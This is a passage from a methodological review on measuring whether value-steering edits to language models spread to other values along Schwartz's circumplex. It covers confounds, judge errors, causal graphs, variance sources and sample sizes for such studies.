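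The gap between steering methods is not evidence for a circle. Abootorabi and colleagues found the same gap using moral foundations theory, which sorts six moral concerns into two families and has no circle or opposing pairs.

### Predicting edits left out of the analysis

A causal network with an arrow for every pair of values can fit any shift matrix, so a good fit to the data used to build it is little evidence that the network is right. A fair comparison tests how well each structure predicts edits that were not used to fit it.

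Suppose the shifts in each replicate edit vary by 0.15 around their true values, and the true shifts depart from the best cosine by about 0.12, roughly as in the running example. The expected squared errors in predicting a new replicate, ignoring uncertainty in the cosine's own coefficients, are:

- **Circle:** 0.15² + 0.12² = 0.037
- **Shifts copied from one earlier edit:** 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045
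- **Shifts averaged over two earlier edits:** 0.15² + 0.15²/2 = 0.034

The circle predicts better than a flexible network when there is data from one earlier edit, but worse when there is data from two. If a flexible network predicts better with plenty of data, this therefore shows only that the circle is incomplete.

Leaving out every edit toward one target favours general rules, because the circle still predicts the shifts from those edits, while a table of separate effects has no entries for them. Both structures should also have to predict shifts better than each value's average shift under other edits does. In the study by Hunter and colleagues, that average predicted changes better than human correlations did.

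### Simulated circles and clusters

Acton and Revelle (2004), in *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure*, tested whether statistics for identifying a circle can tell it from clusters. They simulated 384 samples of 150 or 600 people answering 64 or 128 questionnaire items. In half the samples the items were spread evenly around a circle, and in the other half they were at four points on two perpendicular axes.

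Only four of the ten criteria distinguished circles from clusters. A fifth, the Fisher test, detected whether the two axes were equally long, which can help identify a single dominant axis. The other five were ineffective. Two of those compare each item's angle with its ideal position and probably failed because a map's orientation is arbitrary.

| Criterion | What it measures | Share of variance due to circle or clusters | Almost certainly a circle below |
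|---|---|---|---|
| Gap test | Variance of the gaps between neighbouring items | 3% | 0.03 |
| Variance test 2 | Change in the spread of relative squared coordinates as the axes rotate | 17% | 0.40 |
| Rotation test | Change in how unequal each item's two squared coordinates are | 23% | 0.14 |
| Minkowski test | Change in the total of each item's larger squared coordinate | 55% | 0.06 |

The Minkowski test was the most sensitive. It rotates the axes of the map, adds up the larger of each item's two squared coordinates at every angle, and divides the standard deviation of these totals by their mean. If the items form clusters, the total peaks when the axes pass through them, whereas if they form a circle, the total barely changes. Ten evenly spaced values give a result of about 0.01, and four perfect clusters give 0.19.

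The cut-offs in the table apply after subtracting each person's mean, which corresponds to row centring. Without that step, a general tendency to rate everything highly could cause variance test 2 to misclassify clusters as a circle.

The gap test's cut-off doesn't transfer to ten values, because the test's result depends on the number of items. Four perfect clusters score 0.14 with 64 items but 0.59 with ten values in Schwartz's groups. None of the four criteria checks the order of the values, so a circle in the wrong order can pass them all.

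### Items with similar wording

Even the right order can come from the questionnaire rather than the model's values. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) recovered much of the human structure without collecting any answers. They converted the 57 items of the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They then subtracted the average embedding from each item's embedding and compared the 19 values.

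Similarities between the embeddings of the values correlated at 0.74 with the similarities in human answers across 171 pairs of values, so the wording alone predicted 55% of the variance. Multidimensional scaling produced a roughly circular map. Negative correlations between opposing values appeared in the embeddings only after the subtraction, which works much like centring.

An edit that makes a model favour sentences about status could therefore spread to similarly worded items and produce much of the circle. The questionnaire is also public, so the embedding models may have been trained on it. Pellert and colleagues doubt that memorisation matters much, because they gave the models no information about the aim of reconstructing the values.

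One control is to test whether the circle predicts the shifts beyond what the embeddings predict. Suppose the shifts correlate at 0.5 with the circle and 0.6 with embedding similarity, and the two predictors correlate at 0.7. The partial correlation between the shifts and the circle is

(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.14.

Most of the apparent support for the circle disappears after controlling for how similar the values are in meaning. But this control can remove too much, since similar meaning may be part of what makes two values compatible. Measuring the shifts through choices in concrete situations, worded differently from the material used for the edit, avoids that problem.

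Scoring rules can also create an overlap. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) counts each answer to the World Values Survey for or against one or more of Schwartz's ten values. If one answer raises the stimulation score and lowers the conformity score, the scores will show opposition between the two values whether or not the model treats them as conflicting. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) partly addresses this by giving each of its 140 statements a single primary value, which its regional analyses use even when experts also give the statement a secondary label.

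### Training examples and prompts

Training data can directly teach a model the neighbours of the target value. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, built a separate training set for each of 15 values, such as honesty and empathy. Two other language models then checked the preferred answers against the full list. One found an average of 4.7 values per answer and the other found 5.3, so training on one value also rewarded several others.

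Researchers can reduce the problem by using examples labelled with only one value. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured such examples, CAA's steering vectors resembled the circle less. For training that compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, researchers can also balance how often other values appear in the two kinds of answer. If fairness appears in 60% of the preferred answers in a training set for justice but only 30% of the rejected ones, the edit teaches fairness directly. Choosing examples so that the two rates match prevents this.

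Prompts raise a different problem, because a model trained on text about Schwartz's theory can reproduce the pattern it predicts. The prompts in *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) name a value and add its definition from the theory. One begins, "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power." Spillover from such a prompt may reflect only what the model has learned about how such a person is supposed to answer.

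Researchers can show the model examples of behaviour that express the value, without naming or defining it. They can also ask the unedited model to predict how the edit will change each score. If the actual shifts match that prediction better than they match the circle, role-play is a likely explanation.

Some evidence suggests that naming the values doesn't fully explain the circle. If the instructions were its main source, the differences between the directions from ordinary and instructed responses should contain it, but Han and colleagues found that these differences didn't recover the circle. They also report that the directions shared by both kinds of response aligned strongly with the circle at the level of the four higher-order groups. But instructed responses helped define those shared directions, so this result doesn't rule out role-play.

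### Judges that confuse neighbours

A judge that mistakes one value for its neighbour can report spillover that never happened. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) measured these errors with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. Language models chose the labels treated as correct, and at least one of two human annotators agreed with the label for 95% of the texts. They then asked other models to name the main value in each text and analysed the 20 runs with reliable output.

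The models were right 68% of the time. Neighbouring values accounted for 50.9% of their errors, compared with 24.4% expected from how often each model used each label. Opposite values accounted for 6.4%, compared with an expected 10.8%.

These error rates are enough to produce a false circle. Suppose an edit adds texts that express its target value and changes nothing else. If the errors at two to four steps are evenly spread, each neighbour appears to rise about 11% as much as the target, and every other value about 3% as much. The resulting profile correlates at 0.76 with the circle's cosines.

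The false profile is recognisable because it lacks real opposition, and so fails the test of the far half, and because it is small. In the running example, achievement rises 42% as much as power, whereas average judge error would produce a much smaller rise.

Labelling errors can be much worse for particular pairs of values. The models labelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism. They recognised 47.5% of universalism texts, so an edit that raised only universalism would appear to raise benevolence 62% as much as universalism (29.5/47.5). An edit that raised only benevolence would appear to have almost no effect on universalism. This asymmetry would look like a one-way arrow from universalism to benevolence in a causal network.

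Researchers can correct for known error rates. If *u* and *b* are the true changes in the number of universalism and benevolence texts, and no other values change, then

measured universalism = 0.475*u* + 0.029*b*

measured benevolence = 0.295*u* + 0.818*b*.

Solving the two equations recovers *u* and *b*, and solving ten equations recovers all ten values. This correction magnifies noise, and it needs error rates for the specific judge in use because models make different errors. One model labelled 80% of universalism texts as benevolence, while the best model labelled 86% of all texts correctly.

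The error rates also depend on the task. Chetvergov and colleagues gave the models only the names of the values and made them choose one main value. A judge that reads definitions and scores each value separately may do better. Some confusion will remain, because the two human annotators chose the same value for only 62% of the texts.

### Causal graphs learned from models

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest published case for a directed network. They measured 17 values and traits, including achievement, empathy and social cynicism, in two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT. To vary the answers, they assigned the models 100 invented roles and amplified features from a sparse autoencoder, which gave 2,525 sets of scores.

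The Peter–Clark algorithm turned these scores into a causal graph. It starts with a link between every pair of values, removes links that other values can explain, and then finds the direction of as many remaining links as it can. For comparison, GPT-4o drew a graph based on Schwartz's theory and common sense. Kang and colleagues tested both graphs on 25 new roles and new questions. When one value changed, they compared how often the values downstream of it in the graph changed with how often the other values did.

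| Model and intervention | Learned graph: linked values | Learned graph: other values | Theory-based graph: linked values | Theory-based graph: other values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The learned graph was informative in all four comparisons. The theory-based graph was misleading, because the values it marked as affected changed less often than the others. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structures still differ from human theories.

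The results support a network over GPT-4o's graph but hardly test the circle. The score counts any change, whether a value rose or fell, so it can't detect opposition. The circle also predicts that nearly every value will change in one direction or the other. Several of the 17 measures, such as anxiety disorder, have no place on Schwartz's circle.

The interventions didn't target single values either. Roles changed an average of 14.6 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while features changed about four in each model. The algorithm also assumes that no unmeasured cause affects several values. If two hidden dimensions produced a circle, that assumption would be false, and the algorithm could draw arrows between values that don't influence one another.

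A fairer comparison would edit one value at a time, record the direction of each shift and use the cosines of the angles between values on the circle as the theory's predictions. It would also test the learned graph's predictions on edits toward targets that were not used to learn it.

### Related and contrasting values after fine-tuning

Arora and colleagues come closer to editing one value at a time. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 15 training sets of 637 to 66,509 examples. The models then answered 6,360 prompts about political issues, and another language model listed the values in each answer.

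The most frequent values often included close relatives of the target value. Models trained and prompted for creativity also expressed innovation, those for justice expressed fairness, and those for empathy expressed understanding. This looks like spread to neighbouring values without opposition. But a single sentence can easily receive both labels in such a pair, so the labelling may account for some of the spread.

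Arora and colleagues also report contrasting values, but these probably reflect the models' usual behaviour. After edits toward deception, models already trained to follow instructions most often expressed transparency and accountability. After edits toward violence, the most frequent values included respect and understanding. The edits barely worked, since across all models deception appeared in fewer than 10% of answers and violence in about 3%.

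The published lists also give how often each value appeared after the edit, not how much that changed. In models without earlier instruction training, empathy was among the five most frequent values for 12 of the 14 targets other than empathy, so it may already have been common before the edits and not have risen at all.

The lists show the combined effect of fine-tuning and a prompt that names the target, and in instruction-trained models most of that effect came from the prompt. In one Mistral model, the target appeared in 2.8% of answers before any edit, 4.5% after fine-tuning alone, 42.9% with the prompt alone and 48.8% with both. The lists for such models are therefore little help in judging how the effects of fine-tuning alone spread.

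A defender of the circle can also object that lists of the most frequent values can't show a value becoming less frequent, and that most of the 15 targets are socially approved traits with no clear opposite among the other targets. The results are compatible with edits spreading only to neighbouring values, but they don't rule out a drop in opposing ones.

A separate test with harmful requests gives some support to a single good-to-bad axis. Models edited toward empathy, honesty or legality refused more often than unedited models, and those edited toward deception or violence refused less often. But models edited toward creativity refused least of all these, which a good-to-bad axis doesn't explain. The circle might explain it, because creativity is close to self-direction, which opposes the values concerned with safety and obeying rules.

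## How many edits, prompts and test items are needed

A cosine fit, a correlation with distance and a randomization test all compare a pattern with noise, and the size of a study determines how much noise remains. The number of answers is a poor measure of that size, because a thousand answers spread over three questions contain much less information about a model's values than ten answers to each of 100 questions.

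### Six sources of variation

A shift can change for six reasons, and each conclusion requires repetition at its own level.

| Source | What differs | Conclusion that needs several of them |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | The same prompt, run again | The shift isn't an accident of one answer |
| Paraphrases | The wording of one test item | The shift doesn't depend on a phrase |
| Test items | The situation or statement that expresses the value | The value shifted, not just the answers to a few questions |
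| Replicate edits | The training data or seed, with the same target | Edits toward this value have this effect |
| Target values | The value that the edit aims at | Spillover follows the circle whichever value is the target |
| Models | The system that receives the edit | Language models in general behave this way |

Free text adds a seventh source, the judge that scores it.

Paraphrases and items are the easiest to mix up. Moore and colleagues illustrate the difference with euthanasia. A model should give the same answer to every wording of the question of whether euthanasia is morally acceptable. Whether it should be legal is a different question, and someone may answer yes to one and no to the other without contradiction. Before translation, their dataset has 3,793 questions, which are about 760 distinct questions worded five ways each.

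Suppose each value has *N* items, each item has *V* wordings, and the model answers each wording *R* times. If *I*, *W* and *S* are the standard deviations of the before-and-after differences that come from items, wordings and sampling, then

variance of a value shift = *I*²/*N* + *W*²/(*N* × *V*) + *S*²/(*N* × *V* × *R*).

More wordings shrink the second and third terms but leave the first unchanged. With *I* = 0.8, *W* = 0.6 and no sampling noise, the results are:

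| Items per value | Wordings per item | Prompts per value | Standard error of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.18 |

Thirty different items, each worded one way, measure a value far more precisely than three items with 1,000 paraphrases each, and they need only a hundredth as many prompts. The 3,000 paraphrases measure the response to those three items almost perfectly, but the items may not be typical of the value.

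### Wordings, repeated answers and judges

The largest source of variance depends on the task. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, split the variance of several benchmark scores by source. On MMLU, differences between questions within a category made up 72.2% of the variance of the average score, and all effects of wording together made up 2.7%.

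The share for wording was small only because all the wordings specified the same answer format. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers broke off too early. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Paraphrases of a values item should therefore keep the same scale and answer format.

Three language models judged 141 answers to safety prompts. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement between judges over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%.

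More data can't correct for relying on a single judge or prompt. In a simulation based on human choices between chatbots' answers, Messing calculated the usual 95% confidence interval from one judge and one prompt. The interval's coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 the interval contained the true value only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around a number that reflected that judge and prompt.

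A before-and-after comparison avoids part of this error, because a judge that is equally strict with both versions of a model doesn't change the difference between their scores. The judge's particular reaction to the edited text still adds error. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated this kind of error from about 350,000 judgements. With one judge scoring answers from 0 to 5, the smallest reliably detectable difference between two systems was 0.40 to 1.09 points, even with infinitely many items.

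Those figures are pessimistic, because the nine judges included a deliberately weak one. Reliability was higher with six current models as judges, but adding items still couldn't remove the error. The error almost disappeared when judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each one, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Free-text tests of spillover therefore need several judges, or direct comparisons with each pair of answers shown in both orders.

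Repeating a prompt usually helps less than adding new items, but a single answer can still mislead. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 12,000 responses to a task about unusual uses for plastic bottles in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. Variation between a model's answers to the same prompt made up 10.56% to 33.70% of the total variance. If sampling made up a third of the variance of item differences, removing it would reduce the standard error by only 18%. Using the same number of prompts for new items reduces all three terms of the formula.

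Repeated answers are also useless if they are copies. Anand found that 99.8% of repeated judgements were initially identical because the service had stored the first response and kept returning it, which made the noise appear to be zero.

### Items for a claim about one edit

The amplitude in a fixed-phase fit is a regression slope. If each shift has standard error σ and the errors are independent, its variance is σ² divided by the sum of squared deviations of the cosines, which is 3.89 for ten values without the target, so

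standard error of the amplitude = σ/√3.89 = 0.51σ.

If the paired differences between items have standard deviation *D*, then σ = *D*/√*N*. The amplitude is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors. For an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold, the true amplitude must be another 0.842 standard errors higher, or 2.49 in total. With *D* = 1 and a true amplitude of 0.3,

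*N* = (2.49 × 0.51/0.3)² ≈ 18.

One edit therefore needs about 18 independent items per value, or 180 for all ten values. Halving the amplitude or doubling *D* quadruples the number of items needed.

Locating the peak takes many more items. The sine coefficient has a standard error of σ/√5, so with 18 items per value and an amplitude of 0.3, the peak's angle has a standard error of about 20 degrees. The last column below shows how many items are needed for the peak's 95% interval to be ±18 degrees, or half a step.

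| True amplitude | Items per value to detect it | Items per value to locate the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 87 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 195 |
| 0.1 | 159 | 779 |

The differences for the three invented power items in the running example had a standard deviation of 0.26. If all items varied this little, two per value would be enough to detect an amplitude of 0.3.

Real items probably respond much less uniformly. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built activation vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between test questions and was often reversed. If an edit raised 65% of a value's items by one point and lowered the rest by one point, the value's mean score would rise by 0.3 points, and the changes would have a standard deviation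 of 0.95 across items.

The standard questionnaires are too short for this purpose. The European Social Survey uses a version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire with 21 items. Han and colleagues used the versions with 40 and 57 items to test their activation vectors. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, the smallest amplitudes that one edit has an 80% chance of revealing are:

| Questionnaire | Average items per value | Smallest detectable amplitude |
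|---|---|---|
| 21 items, ten values | 2.1 | 0.87 |
| 40 items, ten values | 4 | 0.63 |
| 57 items, 19 refined values | 3 | 0.49 |

The 57-item version does best despite having fewer items per value than the 40-item version, because the fit uses 18 shifts instead of 9. Averaging over three prompt templates, as Han and colleagues did, helps only a little. If items and wordings contribute 0.8 and 0.6 as before, three independent wordings of each item lower the detectable amplitude of the 40-item version from 0.63 to 0.55, and unlimited wordings would lower it to 0.50.

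Researchers therefore have to write or collect more items, and these have to be independent. If 18 items consist of six groups of three near-copies, and differences within a group correlate at 0.5, the 18 are worth only

18/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 9 independent items.

The figure of 18 also assumes the noise is known from the spread of the items. A researcher who instead estimates the noise from the scatter of the nine shifts around the curve has only seven degrees of freedom and needs about 22 items.

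That scatter also includes real departures from the cosine, which adding items doesn't reduce. If the true shifts depart from the curve by 0.12, as in the running example, the number of items needed to distinguish the cosine from these departures rises to about 24. If the departures were 0.24 or more, a single edit would not give an 80% chance of detecting an amplitude of 0.3, however many items were used.

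### How much edits toward the same value differ

However many test items a researcher uses, the results apply only to the vector, prompt or fine-tuned model tested. A second edit toward the same value may behave differently.

The seven types of prompt that Braun and colleagues compared often produced vectors that pointed in different directions, but none clearly worked better than the others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a thesis that tested 36 behaviours on Llama 2-7B-Chat, found that behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of vector tended to be easy to steer with the others. Two vectors that strengthen power equally could still spill over to different values, so researchers should compare whole shift profiles between replicates, not just the rise in the target value.

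There is less evidence about random seeds. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that splits a behaviour into several component vectors, and reports a second run with a new seed. Both runs recovered broadly similar concepts, such as hacking and misinformation, but they differed in the number of vectors and how finely they divided the concepts. The method still beat a simple difference of averages in every combination of model and layer. Two runs can expose a fragile result, but they are too few to measure the variation between seeds, because a standard deviation estimated from two runs is typically off by about 70%.

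The closest thing to replicate edits for Schwartz's values is a check in *Steering Geometry*, where Abootorabi and colleagues recomputed their vectors from new questions. The correlation with the circle typically changed by 0.05 (the root mean square over two models) for the four methods based on activation differences, and by 0.10 for the three output-based methods. Gaps between the two groups are mostly larger than these changes, but many gaps within each group are not.

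This check is less independent than described. Abootorabi and colleagues describe the new set as 200 questions per value with no overlap, but their dataset contains only 296 questions for hedonism and 336 for interpersonal conformity, too few for two separate sets of 200. They also repeated only the comparison between vectors, so the check doesn't show how much the spillover would vary.

### From one edit to edits in general

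If the measured amplitudes of independent edits average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, about five edits are enough to show that the average amplitude is above zero. A *t* test, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation, has a power of about 86% with five edits and 73% with four. The formula used for items gives (2.49 × 0.2/0.3)² = 2.7, or three edits, which is too few because the formula treats the standard deviation as known, and three edits give a very poor estimate of it.

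Spreading the same answers over more edits is usually worthwhile. Suppose the true amplitudes vary between edits by 0.2. Testing one edit on 90 items per value estimates the average amplitude with a standard error of

√(0.2² + 0.05²) = 0.21,

nearly all of it from the choice of edit. Testing five edits on 18 items each takes the same number of answers after the edits, and the standard error drops to about 0.10.

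Even if the average amplitude is positive, the amplitude for a particular target may be negative. If amplitudes are normally distributed with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 7% of edits have a negative amplitude, so their spillover is the opposite of what the circle predicts. With ten independent edits toward ten targets, the chance that at least one has a negative amplitude is about 50%.

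With one edit per target, researchers also can't tell whether differences in amplitude come from the targets or from the training runs. An edit toward tradition might have a low amplitude because spillover from tradition doesn't follow the circle, or because the training run went badly. Replicates can separate these explanations. If two edits toward tradition both have low amplitudes and two toward power both have high ones, the target is the more likely cause. To make a separate claim about each of the ten targets, researchers would need about five replicates per target, or 50 edits, and more after correcting for ten tests.

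### Ten targets in one model

The same problem applies to models. All edits to one model share its training data and peculiarities, so editing ten targets in one model still gives only one observation of how language models behave in general.

Suppose the average amplitude varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.15, and between edits within a model by 0.2. As an estimate for models in general, the average of ten edits to one model has a standard error of

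√(0.15² + 0.2²/10) = 0.16.

Making two edits to each of five models gives a standard error of √(0.15²/5 + 0.2²/10) = 0.09. Data from one model can't show how much models differ, so a study that made all ten edits to one model would underestimate its standard error as 0.2/√10 = 0.06.

### Checking a published design

Each of the 380 cells in Abootorabi and colleagues' transfer matrix is based on only 20 test items, a tenth of the 200 question pairs for that value. One changed answer therefore moves a cell by five percentage points.

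If an edit flips a tenth of the answers toward a value and none away from it, the expected shift is 10 points. The variance of a single item's change is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the standard error for a cell of 20 items is √(0.09/20) = 0.067, or about 7 points. If a tenth flip in each direction, the expected shift is zero and the standard error is 10 points. In both cases, a single cell can't establish a spillover of a few points.

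A whole row of cells gives a more precise estimate than a single cell, but still not a precise enough one. For 20 values with the target left out, the squared deviations of the cosines from their mean add up to 8.95, so a standard error of 6.7 points per cell gives one edit's amplitude a standard error of 2.2 points. An edit would need an amplitude of about 5.6 points for an 80% chance of detection, which is as large as the smallest average gain any method achieved on its own targets.

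Pooling all 380 cells recovers much of the lost precision. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the common amplitude is 0.5 points, and the design has an 80% chance of detecting an amplitude of 1.25 points. It can therefore show that spillover follows the circle on average, even though the individual cells are almost too noisy to interpret.

But the errors aren't independent, because every edit is scored on the same 20 items for a given value. The 380 cells contain 7,600 comparisons but only 400 distinct test items. Column centring removes an item's tendency to shift under every edit, but not its tendency to shift under related edits. For example, edits toward power and edits toward achievement may both change the answer to a question about a wealthy politician.

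If the errors came in identical pairs for neighbouring edits, the standard error of the common amplitude would rise from 0.5 to about 0.7 points. Each row also comes from a single vector, so the matrix can't show how much of its pattern would replicate.

The average gains on the target are more precise, because each one combines 400 test answers. If a tenth of the answers flip, all in the same direction, the standard error is about 1.5 points. That is still too large to rank five of the seven methods used on the base version of Qwen, because their gains all fall between 8.9 and 10.0 points.

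Enlarging the test set would take very little extra work because it needs no new questions. Even hedonism, the value with the fewest questions, has 96 pairs that the main experiment didn't use. Adding the unused pairs would give every value at least 116 test items and reduce the standard error of a cell from about 7 points to 3.

### Analysing several levels at once

A mixed model estimates the average pattern and the variation at each level together. For a set of edits to several models, it could take this form:

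item shift = elevation + (*A* + *m* + *t* + *r*) × cos(angle from target) + value effect + item effect + error

*A* is the average amplitude, and *m*, *t* and *r* are the amounts by which a particular model, target and replicate edit differ from it. The value effect is how far one value departs from the curve under one edit, and the item effect is an item's tendency to shift under all edits. The software estimates a variance for each of these terms. If *m*, *t* and *r* were left out, every item would count as independent evidence about *A*, and the standard error would be far too small.

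Yes-or-no answers call for a generalized linear mixed model, which works with log-odds. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend such models for AI benchmarks and distinguish a system's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider set of questions the benchmark represents. Claims about values are nearly always about the wider set, so the test items should be treated as a sample from it.

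A cluster bootstrap makes fewer assumptions. It extends the bootstrap over items to whole groups of related answers:

1. Draw models at random, with replacement, if the claim covers models in general.
2. For each target, draw replicate edits within each chosen model.
3. For each value, draw items, and keep all the answers to an item together, including every wording and every edit.
4. Recalculate the shifts, the centring and the amplitude, and repeat to get an interval.

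The ten targets stay fixed, just as the measured values do.

The bootstrap works badly with few groups. With *n* groups, it captures only (*n* − 1)/*n* of the variance between them, which is half with two replicates and 80% with five models. A mixed model avoids this for replicates by pooling their variation across all targets. For a handful of models, a simple alternative is to calculate one average amplitude per model and run a *t* test on those averages. Researchers can also check an interval by simulation with the circumplex package, which generates many datasets like their own and counts how often the interval contains the known true value.

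### Three designs

All the numbers above depend on standard deviations that a researcher won't know in advance, so a pilot should come first. Messing found that a small pilot led to broadly the same conclusions about what to repeat as a full run eight times larger. A pilot with ten items per value can estimate the variation between items to within about 8%, but three replicates of each of two edits can estimate the variation between replicates only to within about 35%. The main study should therefore allow for more variation than the pilot shows.

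The table assumes item differences with a standard deviation of about 1 and an amplitude of 0.3.

| | Pilot | Claim about one edit | Claim about a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 | 1 | At least 6, from unrelated families |
| Target values | 2 | 1 | All 10 |
| Edits per target and model | 3 | 1 | At least 2 |
| Items per value | 10 | 25 to detect the curve, about 90 to locate its peak | 20 |
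| Wordings per item | 3 | 3 | 1 or more |
| Answers per wording | 2, not stored copies | 1 or more | 1 |
| Judges, for free text | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Analysis | Mixed model, to estimate the variation at each level | Cosine fit with a bootstrap over items | Mixed model, or a *t* test on one average per model |

The pilot takes 4,200 answers, including those from the unedited model. The smallest version of the last design takes about 25,000 answers and 120 edits. That is affordable for prompts and activation vectors, but 120 rounds of fine-tuning may not be. Using fewer targets would save money but leave parts of the circle untested. A map also needs many edits, because with only three, any ten values fall on a perfect circle.

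To compare two methods, researchers should apply both to the same models, targets and items, match how much the methods strengthen their targets, and analyse the difference in amplitude for each model.
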